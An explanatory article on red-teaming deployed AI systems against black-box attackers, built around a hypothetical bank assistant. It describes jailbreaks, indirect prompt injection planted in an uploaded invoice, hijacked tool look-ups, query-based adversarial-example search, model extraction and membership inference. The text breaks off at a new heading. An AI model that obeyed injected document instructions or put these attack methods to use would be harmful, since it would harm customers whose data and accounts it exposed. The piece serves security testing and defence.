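# Red-teaming deployed AI systems against attackers with limited knowledge of the model

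## What does it mean to attack an AI system without knowing how it works?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it do something its owner did not intend, or to extract something its owner meant to keep. An attacker may want a spam filter to let a fraudulent message through, a chatbot to write something it should refuse, or an automated assistant to give away a stranger's records. Researchers call the study of such attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. Early work dealt with predictive systems, which sort inputs into categories or estimate a number. The field now also covers generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. A chatbot is a generative system built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives.

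Most people who attack a deployed system, meaning one already open to users, can reach it only through the interfaces every user has, such as a text box or an upload button. An attack made this way, with little or no knowledge of the system's internals, is called a *black-box attack*.

Suppose a bank puts a customer assistant on its website and in its app. Anyone can ask it about opening hours or mortgage terms. A customer who logs in can also upload a document, such as a payslip or an invoice, and ask what it means. The assistant can look up that logged-in customer's balance and recent transactions, but it cannot move money. This is an ordinary product for 2026. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* that Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC were launching chatbots in their apps so that customers could ask about their transactions in everyday language.

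### Knowledge and capability

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, provides the usual definitions. It sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders study the case because it shows how a system holds up against the worst adversary it could face. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system. *Grey-box attacks* fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights), or might have the parameters but not the training data.

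Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they need no knowledge of the system and run through interfaces that exist for normal use. "Practical" here describes how little an attacker needs to start. Black-box attacks are not necessarily the most successful, since an attacker with full knowledge can do everything a black-box attacker can and more. The categories also overlap. If the bank mentions in a press release whose language model it uses, anyone who reads it gains some knowledge of the system and moves slightly from black-box towards grey-box.

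An attacker's knowledge of a system is distinct from their capability, which is what they can submit to the system, see in its outputs, or plant where it will read it. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities. Two of them, control over part of the training data and control over the model itself, mostly concern how the model is built or who has a copy of it. The other two matter most to an outsider attacking a finished product. *Query access* is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Resource control* is the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the system takes in while it runs.

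An attacker may have only one of the two, knowledge of the system or access to it. A contractor who once worked on the bank's assistant may remember a great deal about its design but have no account to reach it with. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, describes the opposite case, in which someone runs a model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the parameters even from the machine's owner. That person can query the model without limit but knows nothing about how it works inside.

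Most attackers can submit only a limited number of inputs. The operator may cap requests per hour, each request may cost money, and a flood of odd requests may arouse suspicion. The number of inputs that an attacker or tester can submit is called the *query budget*. An attack that needs ten queries is within reach of more attackers than one that needs a hundred thousand.

Researchers reach wrong conclusions when they mix up these assumptions about what the attacker knows. Suya and colleagues found published attacks that seemed to beat older ones only because the newer attacks were designed for an attacker who knew more. In one case, they let the older method use a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the target that the attacker controls, and the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

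### What comes back

An attacker with query access learns from the system's replies, so how much they can learn depends largely on what the interface returns. It may return full scores, only a label, free text, just a notice that it has blocked the request, or nothing.

Scores and labels are outputs of classifiers, which the bank might use to sort uploads. For each upload *x*, the classifier computes a score for each of *N* categories, *p*(*x*) = (*p*₁, …, *p*_N), where the scores add up to 1, and assigns the category with the highest score as the label. Suppose one file scores 0.62 for payslip, 0.30 for invoice and 0.08 for everything else. If a small change to the file raises the invoice score to 0.33, an attacker who sees all the scores learns that the change pushed the file towards "invoice", while one who sees only the label gets "payslip" both times and learns only that the change was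 too small to alter the label. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use the scores *score-based* and attacks that use only the label *decision-based*.

Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely categories. Google's image-labelling service draws on tens of thousands of labels, and as Suya and colleagues note, scores for all of them would hardly help an ordinary user. Published attacks designed for this setting do not outperform those that use only the label, even though the scores give attackers more information. The survey found only one such attack. Suya and colleagues then devised a better one, but it still did worse than an existing label-only attack. They suspect that the setting is technically difficult as well as neglected. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use the label, so a defender assessing what a level of feedback exposes also has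 to count the attacks that need less feedback.

Free-text answers are hard to place on this scale. A chatbot's answer usually contains no number that the attacker can try to raise or lower, although some interfaces also return the probability that the model gave to each word. But the answer may include the reason for a refusal, or a phrase from a document that the attacker has never seen. The same question may also get a different answer the next time. Some interfaces let users change how random the model's choice of words is, though the bank's chat window would not.

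An attacker who sees only a "blocked" notice learns that some part of the system rejected the attempt, but not which part. In the most restricted case, the attacker gets no feedback at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malicious software to get past a victim's detection program and cannot query the program beforehand. That attacker gets one try and learns nothing from a failure. The victim loses this protection if the malware author can buy the same detection program and query it directly.

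### The model and the system around it

The bank's assistant is a language model embedded in a good deal of ordinary software, though to an outsider it looks like a single thing that answers questions. The software begins every conversation with hidden instructions written by the bank, known as a *system prompt*, that set out how the assistant should behave. Filters may check inputs and outputs. Another component fetches documents relevant to the question, and tools let the assistant act, in this case by looking up an account. The bank also requires users to log in, limits their use and keeps records.

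The language model receives most of this material as a single stream of text. The bank's instructions, the customer's question and the text of an uploaded invoice all arrive this way, with no separate channel to mark which parts are commands and which are data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security weaknesses to this lack of separation. They compare it with SQL injection, a flaw known for decades, in which a database executes something that a stranger typed into a form.

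Whether such a weakness does damage depends on the software around the model. Imagine that the bank's look-up tool accepts any account number, and that the hidden instructions tell the model to ask only for the customer's own. An attacker who gets round those instructions can then read other people's accounts. If the tool instead takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any account number the model supplies, the attacker cannot read those accounts, even though the model is just as easy to mislead. Real banks already set similar limits on other companies' software. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), large US banks let outside AI agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own.

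*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) applies a principle of ordinary computer security to AI. A system can be secure even if its parts are not, provided the right controls surround them. Parts that are each safe can also combine into something unsafe, as when one component reads strangers' documents, another reads private accounts, and nobody has considered what happens when a single conversation uses both. Testing the language model alone therefore doesn't show whether the bank's assistant is safe or unsafe.

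### What an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the property the attack damages: the integrity of the system's work, the privacy of information, or the availability of the service. For generative systems, they add a fourth goal, misuse.

*Wrong output* is the oldest of these goals. The attacker wants the classifier to mistake an invoice for a payslip, or the assistant to summarise a contract falsely. *Forbidden output* is content that the system can produce but that its safeguards should hold back. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusal, filters and account monitoring. A *jailbreak* is an input that a user crafts to get forbidden output. Wrong output often harms the person relying on the answer, whereas forbidden output gives the user what they asked for and usually harms somebody else, if it harms anyone.

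*Stolen information* may include other customers' records, the system's hidden instructions, pieces of the training data, or knowledge of the model itself, which an attacker can use to prepare a stronger attack. *Loss of service* covers anything that makes the system slow, expensive or useless for others. Some attackers cause it by submitting inputs that take unusually long to process, which requires only black-box access.

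That leaves *hijacked actions*, where the attacker gets the system to use its tools for the attacker's purposes. The NIST taxonomy classifies this under integrity, but it deserves its own name because a tool call takes effect at once, while a misleading sentence does harm only if somebody believes it. Researchers have studied this part of the problem least, and there is much more evidence on how attackers get in than on what they can then do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools. About 66% of the papers dealt mainly with weaknesses on the input side, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and only 4.7% dealt mainly with actions, such as the misuse of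 tools. The two are linked, since a bad input is the usual route to a bad action.

### Red-teaming and the threat model

*Red-teaming* is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures. The colour comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. Red-teaming became more widely known in AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hackers' conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming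 exercise until then.

In cybersecurity, NIST defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP (2026). The glossary of the NIST taxonomy defines AI red teaming more broadly, as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", and includes flaws that nobody provoked on purpose. Programs now do part of this testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which one model generates the test inputs, the target answers them, and a third model, the *judge*, decides whether each answer counts as a failure.

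Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams have narrowed a broad exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in models, and neglect the systems in which the models run. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the stages in which a conventional red team agrees the terms of the job and scans the surrounding software for weaknesses. Some specialists oppose merging the two fields because they think AI differs in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity methods would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For black-box testing, at least, Sinha and colleagues have the stronger case for combining them, because an outsider cannot see where the model stops and the rest of the software begins, and will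 exploit a weakness in either.

Before testing starts, someone has to decide which attackers to imitate. A *threat model* describes who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what they can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a bank vault to explain why this matters. A bank worried about burglars will give its red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about people talking their way in will give it the staff files. The choice of attacker determines what the exercise can find. A vault that withstands lockpicks may still be vulnerable to a persuasive visitor, so a bank that tests only against burglars will overestimate its security.

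For the customer assistant, a short threat model might cover three attackers.

| Attacker | What they know | What they can do | What comes back | What they may want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user of the website | Whatever the bank has made public | Ask general questions, within the bank's limits | Free text, or a "blocked" notice | Forbidden output, the hidden instructions, a false statement in the bank's name, loss of service |
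| Paying customer | The same, plus experience of how the assistant handles an account | Ask questions, upload documents, set off look-ups of their own account | Free text that includes their own account data | Other customers' records, a wrong answer to hold the bank to |
| Someone who controls only a document, such as the sender of an invoice that a customer uploads | Perhaps only that customers upload invoices | Write the document, but ask nothing | Normally nothing | A false summary, the customer's account details, hijacked look-ups |

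All three are black-box attackers with nearly the same knowledge, and they differ mainly in capability. The customer can do the most, but persisting is risky because the bank has the customer's name and address. The sender of the invoice has no query access and relies on resource control. Instructions the sender hides in the invoice are an *indirect prompt injection*, and the likely victim is the customer who innocently uploaded it.

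The rows describe positions, and one person can occupy several. The sender of the invoice can also visit the public website, or open an account and see how the assistant treats documents before sending one to a victim. A red team that tests each row in isolation would miss attacks that combine positions. The table also omits the employee with access to the hidden instructions, the supplier who tampers with the model before the bank receives it, and the thief who copies the parameters. Majumdar and colleagues observe that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. A black-box exercise can reasonably leave all these people out, as long as nobody later treats a good result as evidence that the system is safe from them.

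## How can an outsider find a model's errors from its answers alone?

Suppose someone wants the bank's upload classifier to label an invoice as a payslip, without changing the picture so much that a clerk would notice. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. Random changes to the picture seldom produce one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Much smaller changes, chosen to fool the classifier, made it get every digit wrong.

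The attacker therefore has to know how to change the image. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and the classifier's score for "payslip" depends on all of them. The *gradient* of the score gives, for each number, how fast the score would rise if that number went up a little. If the attacker moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the score, the tiny changes add up to a different label. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient exactly. An outsider can't, but can use one of three published methods: work out the changes on a different model, estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns, or infer it from the labels.

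A *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "payslip", while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks are much harder, so figures for the two kinds aren't directly comparable.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker who has a surrogate model for the same task can use full knowledge of the surrogate to build adversarial images, then submit them to the target. This works to the extent that the attack *transfers*, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. In the simplest version, the attacker needs only a surrogate and the data to train it, with no feedback from the target.

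Szegedy and colleagues were the first to report that adversarial examples transfer between deep networks, at widely varying rates. They made adversarial examples for each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five, which mislabelled between 2% and 87% of them. They also split 60,000 training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. The second network mislabelled 5.9% of the examples that had always fooled the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes, the error rate rose to 43%, while the rate for equally enlarged noise stayed below 3%.

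The attacker in these experiments still needed a proper set of training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do without one. They started with a small number of images, generated variations, and trained the surrogate on the target's labels for them. The targets were classifiers that three commercial services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, had trained automatically. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the surrogate. With only 800 queries used to train each surrogate, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

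These figures come from attacks on classifiers that the three services had trained on a public collection of handwritten digits, which the researchers uploaded. Nobody else was using those classifiers, so people overstate the results when they cite them, as they often do, as attacks on commercial AI products. Any wrong digit counted as a success. The changes were also fairly large, since each pixel could move by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit readable but visibly altered. The experiment does establish that an attacker can get this far with only the model's labels, without knowing its design or training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues wrote that they threw away the probabilities that Amazon's service returned.

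The surrogate did not have to be as accurate as the target. MetaMind's classifier identified 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly, while the surrogate trained to imitate it managed 81.20%. Another surrogate, whose training began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67% accuracy, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. For transfer, the surrogate has to be sensitive to the same changes as the target, even if it is right less often. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of surrogate and target were correlated. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task draw the boundaries between categories in similar places. The similarity can extend across quite different techniques. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples transferred among neural networks,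 decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers (which compare an input with stored examples) and other kinds of model.

But the boundaries are only similar, and how similar they are depends partly on how closely the surrogate matches the target. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer from easy to hard: between networks of the same design trained on different data, then between different designs for the same task, then between networks for different tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, add that surrogates become much less useful when the two models belong to different families or their data come from different domains. An attacker would therefore probably learn little about the bank's classifier of scanned payslips from a surrogate trained on holiday photos.

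An adversarial image built on one model is less likely to transfer to another if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. To get any wrong label, the attacker only has to push the image out of its correct category, which both models have learned to recognise. A targeted attack has to move the image into one particular neighbouring category, so the neighbouring categories must also be arranged in much the same way in both models. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack by Yanpei Liu and others on the commercial classifier Clarifai. The attack made no queries while building the images, but only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

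The target's training can make an even larger difference. In *adversarial training*, developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way, and their transfer attack then succeeded 1.31% of the time. The protection was weaker against changes larger than those used in training. The rate rose to 10.30% when the attacker made changes a third larger, and a classifier trained against changes half the size mislabelled 38.54% of the original attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) likewise found less transfer between networks after strong adversarial training, and between larger networks.

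An attacker who relies on transfer alone cannot tell beforehand which of these conditions hold. The attack may work on the first attempt or never, and a failure gives little idea of what to change. A defender also learns little from one failed transfer test, since the tester may just have picked a poor surrogate.

### Search guided by returned scores

If the target returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the target itself and no longer needs a surrogate. The textbook method is called *finite differences*. Let *f*(*x*) be the score that the target gives image *x* for the label the attacker wants. Let *e* stand for a change in just one of the image's numbers, or coordinates, and let *h* be a small amount. The slope in that coordinate is approximately

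(*f*(*x* + *he*) − *f*(*x* − *he*)) / 2*h*

To estimate the slope, the attacker records the score with one input number raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divides the difference in scores by the distance between the two input values. If the payslip score is 0.3004 with one pixel's red value raised by 0.01, and 0.3000 with it lowered by 0.01, the slope is about 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02. The method works because a classifier's scores usually change smoothly, even where its label stays the same.

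A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates. Measuring the gradient takes two queries per coordinate, or 301,056 in total. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 536,406. The gradient is valid only near the point where the attacker measured it, so the attacker needs a new one for each step, and a targeted attack may take hundreds of steps. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one step on the 224 by 224 image would take about two and three-quarter hours.

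Chen, Zhang and colleagues made such a search feasible by measuring only part of the gradient at a time. Their method, ZOO, measured a few coordinates, changed them, and then moved on to others, starting with the pixels likely to matter most. It was about as effective as one of the best white-box attacks of the time, but still needed a great many queries.

Later methods *sample directions* instead. The attacker picks a random pattern that raises some pixels and lowers all the others, then compares the scores from adding and subtracting it. The attacker keeps some of the pattern if adding it gives the higher score, or some of its opposite if subtracting it does. A weighted average over many such patterns points roughly in the direction that increases the score.

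This saves queries even though each comparison still yields only one number, mainly because the attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. A direction that is only slightly better than random will still raise the score, and the next step can correct part of the error. Changing all the pixels together also helps. When no pixel may change by more than a small amount, changing a hundred of them in exactly the right way achieves very little, because the other 150,000 stay the same. Changing all of them in roughly the right way achieves more, even if many move in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on standard image collections succeeded more than 70% of the time after recovering only the direction, up or down, of the 20–30% of coordinates with the steepest slopes. Neighbouring pixels also tend to matter in similar ways, so an attacker can often treat a patch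 of the image as one coordinate.

Ilyas and colleagues used sampled directions to run targeted attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No pixel could change by more than 5% of its range. With all the scores available, a whole attack typically took 11,550 queries, about one forty-sixth of the number needed to compute a single finite-difference gradient for the same image. They also tested attacks when the classifier returned less information.

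| What the classifier returned | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

By this measure, hiding every score but the top one meant the attack needed about four times as many queries, and hiding that score too multiplied the number by another fifty. These figures are for the methods of 2018, and later attacks need considerably fewer queries. Ilyas and colleagues also got Google's image service to label a photograph of skiers as a dog, although it returned scores for only some of its labels. That was a single demonstration, so it does not give a success rate, and it allowed twice as much change per pixel as the other tests.

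*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) tested a score-guided attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 10,000 queries for each. Against a transformer, a type of network also used for language models, the attack succeeded every time and took a median of 79 queries, compared with 102 for Square Attack, an older method based on random search. The new method had a higher average, 311 queries against 204, because some photographs took it far more queries. On a classifier with an older, convolutional design, Square Attack had the lower median, 31 against 66. Neither method was better on every measure, but both typically needed only about 100 queries or fewer.

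Part of the difference between 11,550 queries and 79 eight years later comes from an easier goal, because Krone and colleagues ran untargeted attacks. They also tested an adversarially trained classifier, this time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Their attack succeeded on only 18 of 100 images. A strong white-box attack did no better, which shows that the classifier had become harder to fool and that the attacker's limited knowledge was not the obstacle. The median for this test, 414 queries, covers only the successes, as do all the query counts in the paper. An estimate of how many queries an attacker would need against that classifier must also include the 82 failures.

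Score-guided search depends on the model's scores, which an operator can hide, round or add noise to. Some ways of training a model also leave the score almost flat around ordinary inputs, so there is too little slope to measure. The errors may still remain, and an attacker can search for them using only the model's labels.

### Search guided by the label alone

Most small changes to a clear picture don't change its label, so an attacker learns from the label only near the *decision boundary*, where a tiny change can move the picture from one category to another. Label-only methods therefore first find the boundary, then stay near it.

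Researchers first solved this problem for classifiers much simpler than today's. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticized earlier work on evading spam filters for assuming that the attacker knew the filter perfectly. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier from its answers to evade it, and demonstrated them on spam data. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of a message, such as the presence of a certain word, by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its boundary is flat, so what an attacker learns about it at one point holds everywhere. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the approach to classifiers in which one of two categories forms a region without dents or holes, and the number of queries still grew only moderately with the number of features. Neither approach works on deep networks, whose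 boundaries bend in far more complicated ways.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that classify natural images. To get an invoice classified as a payslip, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier already calls a payslip and gradually makes it look more like the invoice. The usual approach starts with the invoice and looks for a change that turns its label into "payslip". After each small random change, the attacker checks the label and keeps the change only if the answer is still "payslip". The picture moves along the classifier's decision boundary until the method can bring it no closer to the invoice.

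The attack ended with changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it needed far more queries. On one widely used network it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, whereas a white-box method called DeepFool needed about 44 passes through the network. Most of those queries went into making an already tiny change even smaller. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat in a picture that the network still called a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also tried two commercial classifiers by Clarifai, for brands and celebrities, and found them harder to fool than the research models. Some of the successful images had slightly visible noise.

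The random walk wastes queries because it discards every move that crosses the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use the information from those moves as well. From a point at the boundary, the attacker tries small moves in many random directions, of which about half keep the wanted label and half lose it. The average of the moves that kept it, minus the average of those that lost it, points away from the boundary and into the wanted category. This direction approximates the gradient that score-guided methods measure, but the attacker needs only yes-or-no answers to find it. The estimate holds only close to the boundary, so the attacker must keep returning there, which takes more queries.

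Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though the number depends on the attacker's goal, the permitted change, the input size and how the developers trained the target. Liu and colleagues point out that label-only methods quickly become less efficient as the number of coordinates grows. These methods also need a starting input with the wanted label, which is easy to find for payslips but may not be for a category whose members the attacker has never seen. All these searches submit long runs of nearly identical images, so an operator who compares incoming requests may notice them.

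### What carries over to language models

Most of this mathematics assumes that an input can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but text can't. A language model reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies one hundredth of the way from "invoice" to "payslip". The finite-difference formula therefore can't be applied, since *x* + *he* is not a sentence. The label-only search has the same problem, because it blends two pictures in different proportions to find the point where the label changes, and two questions can't be blended this way. Replacing a single word may also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Vassilev and colleagues therefore name the discreteness of text and the need to respect its meaning as the main challenges for attacks on language systems.

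When a model answers in free text, attackers need a rule for deciding which of two answers is closer to what they want before they can search for a better input. A person can compare the answers, or another model can score them. The search then favours inputs whose answers score highly, even when the scores are wrong. If the chatbot's answers vary between attempts, a higher score may be due to chance. A plain refusal is easier to recognise and can be used much like a label, though a chatbot can also comply partially or give a confident but useless answer.

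Other parts of the approach carry over well to language models. An attacker can still try several changes, keep the one that works best and continue from there, since this requires neither slopes nor small steps. If an interface returns the probability of each word, the attacker can again use numbers to guide the search. The idea of transfer carries over most directly, because it only requires two models to share a weakness. Many language models learn from similar text, and anyone can download capable ones to use as surrogates. Whether and how often attacks transfer between language models has to be measured on those models, and cannot be inferred from the rates for digit classifiers.

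Jailbreaking a chatbot is easier than making an adversarial image in one respect, since the input can look bizarre. An adversarial image has to look innocent because somebody may inspect it, whereas the person jailbreaking a chatbot writes the input and reads the output alone. Concealment matters again when the victim is someone else, such as a customer who uploads the attacker's invoice to a bank's assistant. If the assistant reads the invoice as an image, the attacker can again make tiny changes to its pixels.

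## What can be learned about a model or its data through the ordinary interface?

A model's answers help attackers find its errors, but they also contain information about the model and its training data. Some attackers want that information for its own sake. A rival of the bank might want to copy the model that scores loan applications, and a journalist might want to read the assistant's hidden instructions. Both could attempt this with only query access.

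### Copying a model exactly

*Model extraction*, or model stealing, means building a copy of a model from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish between attackers who want *accuracy*, a copy that does the job as well as the original, and those who want *fidelity*, a copy that gives the same answers, mistakes included. A bank copying a rival's model would settle for accuracy, while someone who plans to practise on the copy before attacking the real model would prefer fidelity.

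With simple models, fidelity can be cheap. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, that let customers train a model on their own data and then query it online. (An API is an interface for programs rather than people.) One common type of model, logistic regression, answers yes-or-no questions such as whether to grant a loan. It computes its score *p* from the applicant's features *x*, a list of weights *w* and a constant *β*:

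*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *β*)), which rearranges to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*

The attacker chooses *x* and sees *p*, so only *w* and *β* are unknown, and each query gives one linear equation in them. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns and usually takes *d* + 1 queries to solve. Suppose the only feature is income, and the model returns 0.50 for an income of 30,000 and 0.73 for 40,000. The left-hand side is then 0 for the first query and about 1 for the second, so it rises by about 0.1 for every extra thousand, and the two answers determine both *w* and *β*.

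Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regression models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries. They used a different method to copy two decision trees on BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each copy agreed with its original on every input tested, and the slowest attack took about 35 minutes. BigML's minimum charge for 1,000 queries was between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription. At those rates, the largest attack would have cost no more than about $20.

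The researchers copied only models they had trained themselves on public data, and those models were tiny by today's standards. But the results show that an attacker with a copy can avoid the owner's per-query charges and can practice evading a fraud or spam filter in private. A copy can also expose training data. Some types of model store training examples as part of their parameters, and the researchers recovered significant information about individual examples from one such type.

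All four attacks relied on precise scores. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, their copies of several types of model still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but making them took up to 100 times as many queries.

### The width of a language model

Nobody has a comparable method for recovering a whole large language model, which has far more parameters and takes tokens as input. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of such models, and with it the hidden dimension, which developers often keep secret.

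To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 for GPT-4). Just before scoring them, the model condenses the text so far into a much shorter list of numbers, *g*. The length of *g* is the model's *width*, *h*, typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies *g* by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get the full list of scores, *z* = *Wg*.

The 100,000 scores therefore contain only *h* numbers' worth of independent information. In a toy model with a width of 2, if an observer has the lists of scores for two unrelated inputs, the scores for any third input are some multiple of the first list plus some multiple of the second. In a model with a width of 2,048, the lists for 2,048 unrelated inputs can be independent, but every later list is a combination of those. An observer can therefore find the width by counting the independent lists. Carlini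 and colleagues checked this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, and the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of scores. Several returned the top few scores and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called *logit bias*. Together, these two features let an attacker recover the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models.

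| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the practical gain is small. Width gives a hint of a model's total size, but they saw no immediate use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. The result matters more as proof that an outsider can recover exact parameters of a commercial language model.

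OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had calculated that the attack was about ten times cheaper for a user who could both adjust scores and see them, so they suggested allowing either feature but not both in the same request. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because they could still reconstruct the scores if they could adjust them and see only which words the model chose.

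### Was this record in the training data?

*Membership inference* tests whether a record the attacker already has was part of a model's training data. This can do harm if, for example, a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, because membership then reveals a patient's diagnosis. Copyright holders can use the same tests to check whether a developer trained on their books.

The tests work because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that most of these tests look for texts to which the model gives an unusually high probability. A cliché gets a high probability even if the model has never seen that exact sentence, so stronger tests compare the model's score for a text with two estimates: the score from a model that had seen the text and the score from one that had not.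 The attacker makes these estimates by training several *reference models* on similar data.

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference, which tries to determine if a given text was in the training data, works on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two possible reasons why it is difficult. Developers train on enormous collections and may go through them only once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts inside and outside the collection also overlap. If the training data lacks a certain news report but contains a dozen articles that quote it, it's unclear whether the report should count as included.

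Other researchers had published more encouraging results, but *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in many of their tests. The researchers had gathered "members" and "non-members" after the fact instead of assigning texts to the training data at random. In all six datasets the paper examined, a simple classifier that looked only at which words a text contained, and never used the language model, found strong differences between the two groups. For example, if all the non-members dated from after the model's training, a test could score well by spotting mentions of recent events, without measuring what the model remembers.

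*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) settles part of the dispute. It tested an attack that used reference language models trained at a scale nobody had tried before, and the attack easily beat random guessing. Training data therefore does leave a trace, but weak tests often miss it, and strong ones require the attacker to train several language models, which is far beyond what a stranger using the bank's chat window can do. Even a test that is right only 55% of the time beats random guessing, and it would be useless as evidence about any one patient or book.

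Smaller models may be more exposed. If the bank trained its upload classifier by going over a few thousand customers' payslips many times, neither of the two reasons for the difficulty would protect it much.

### Recovering hidden text

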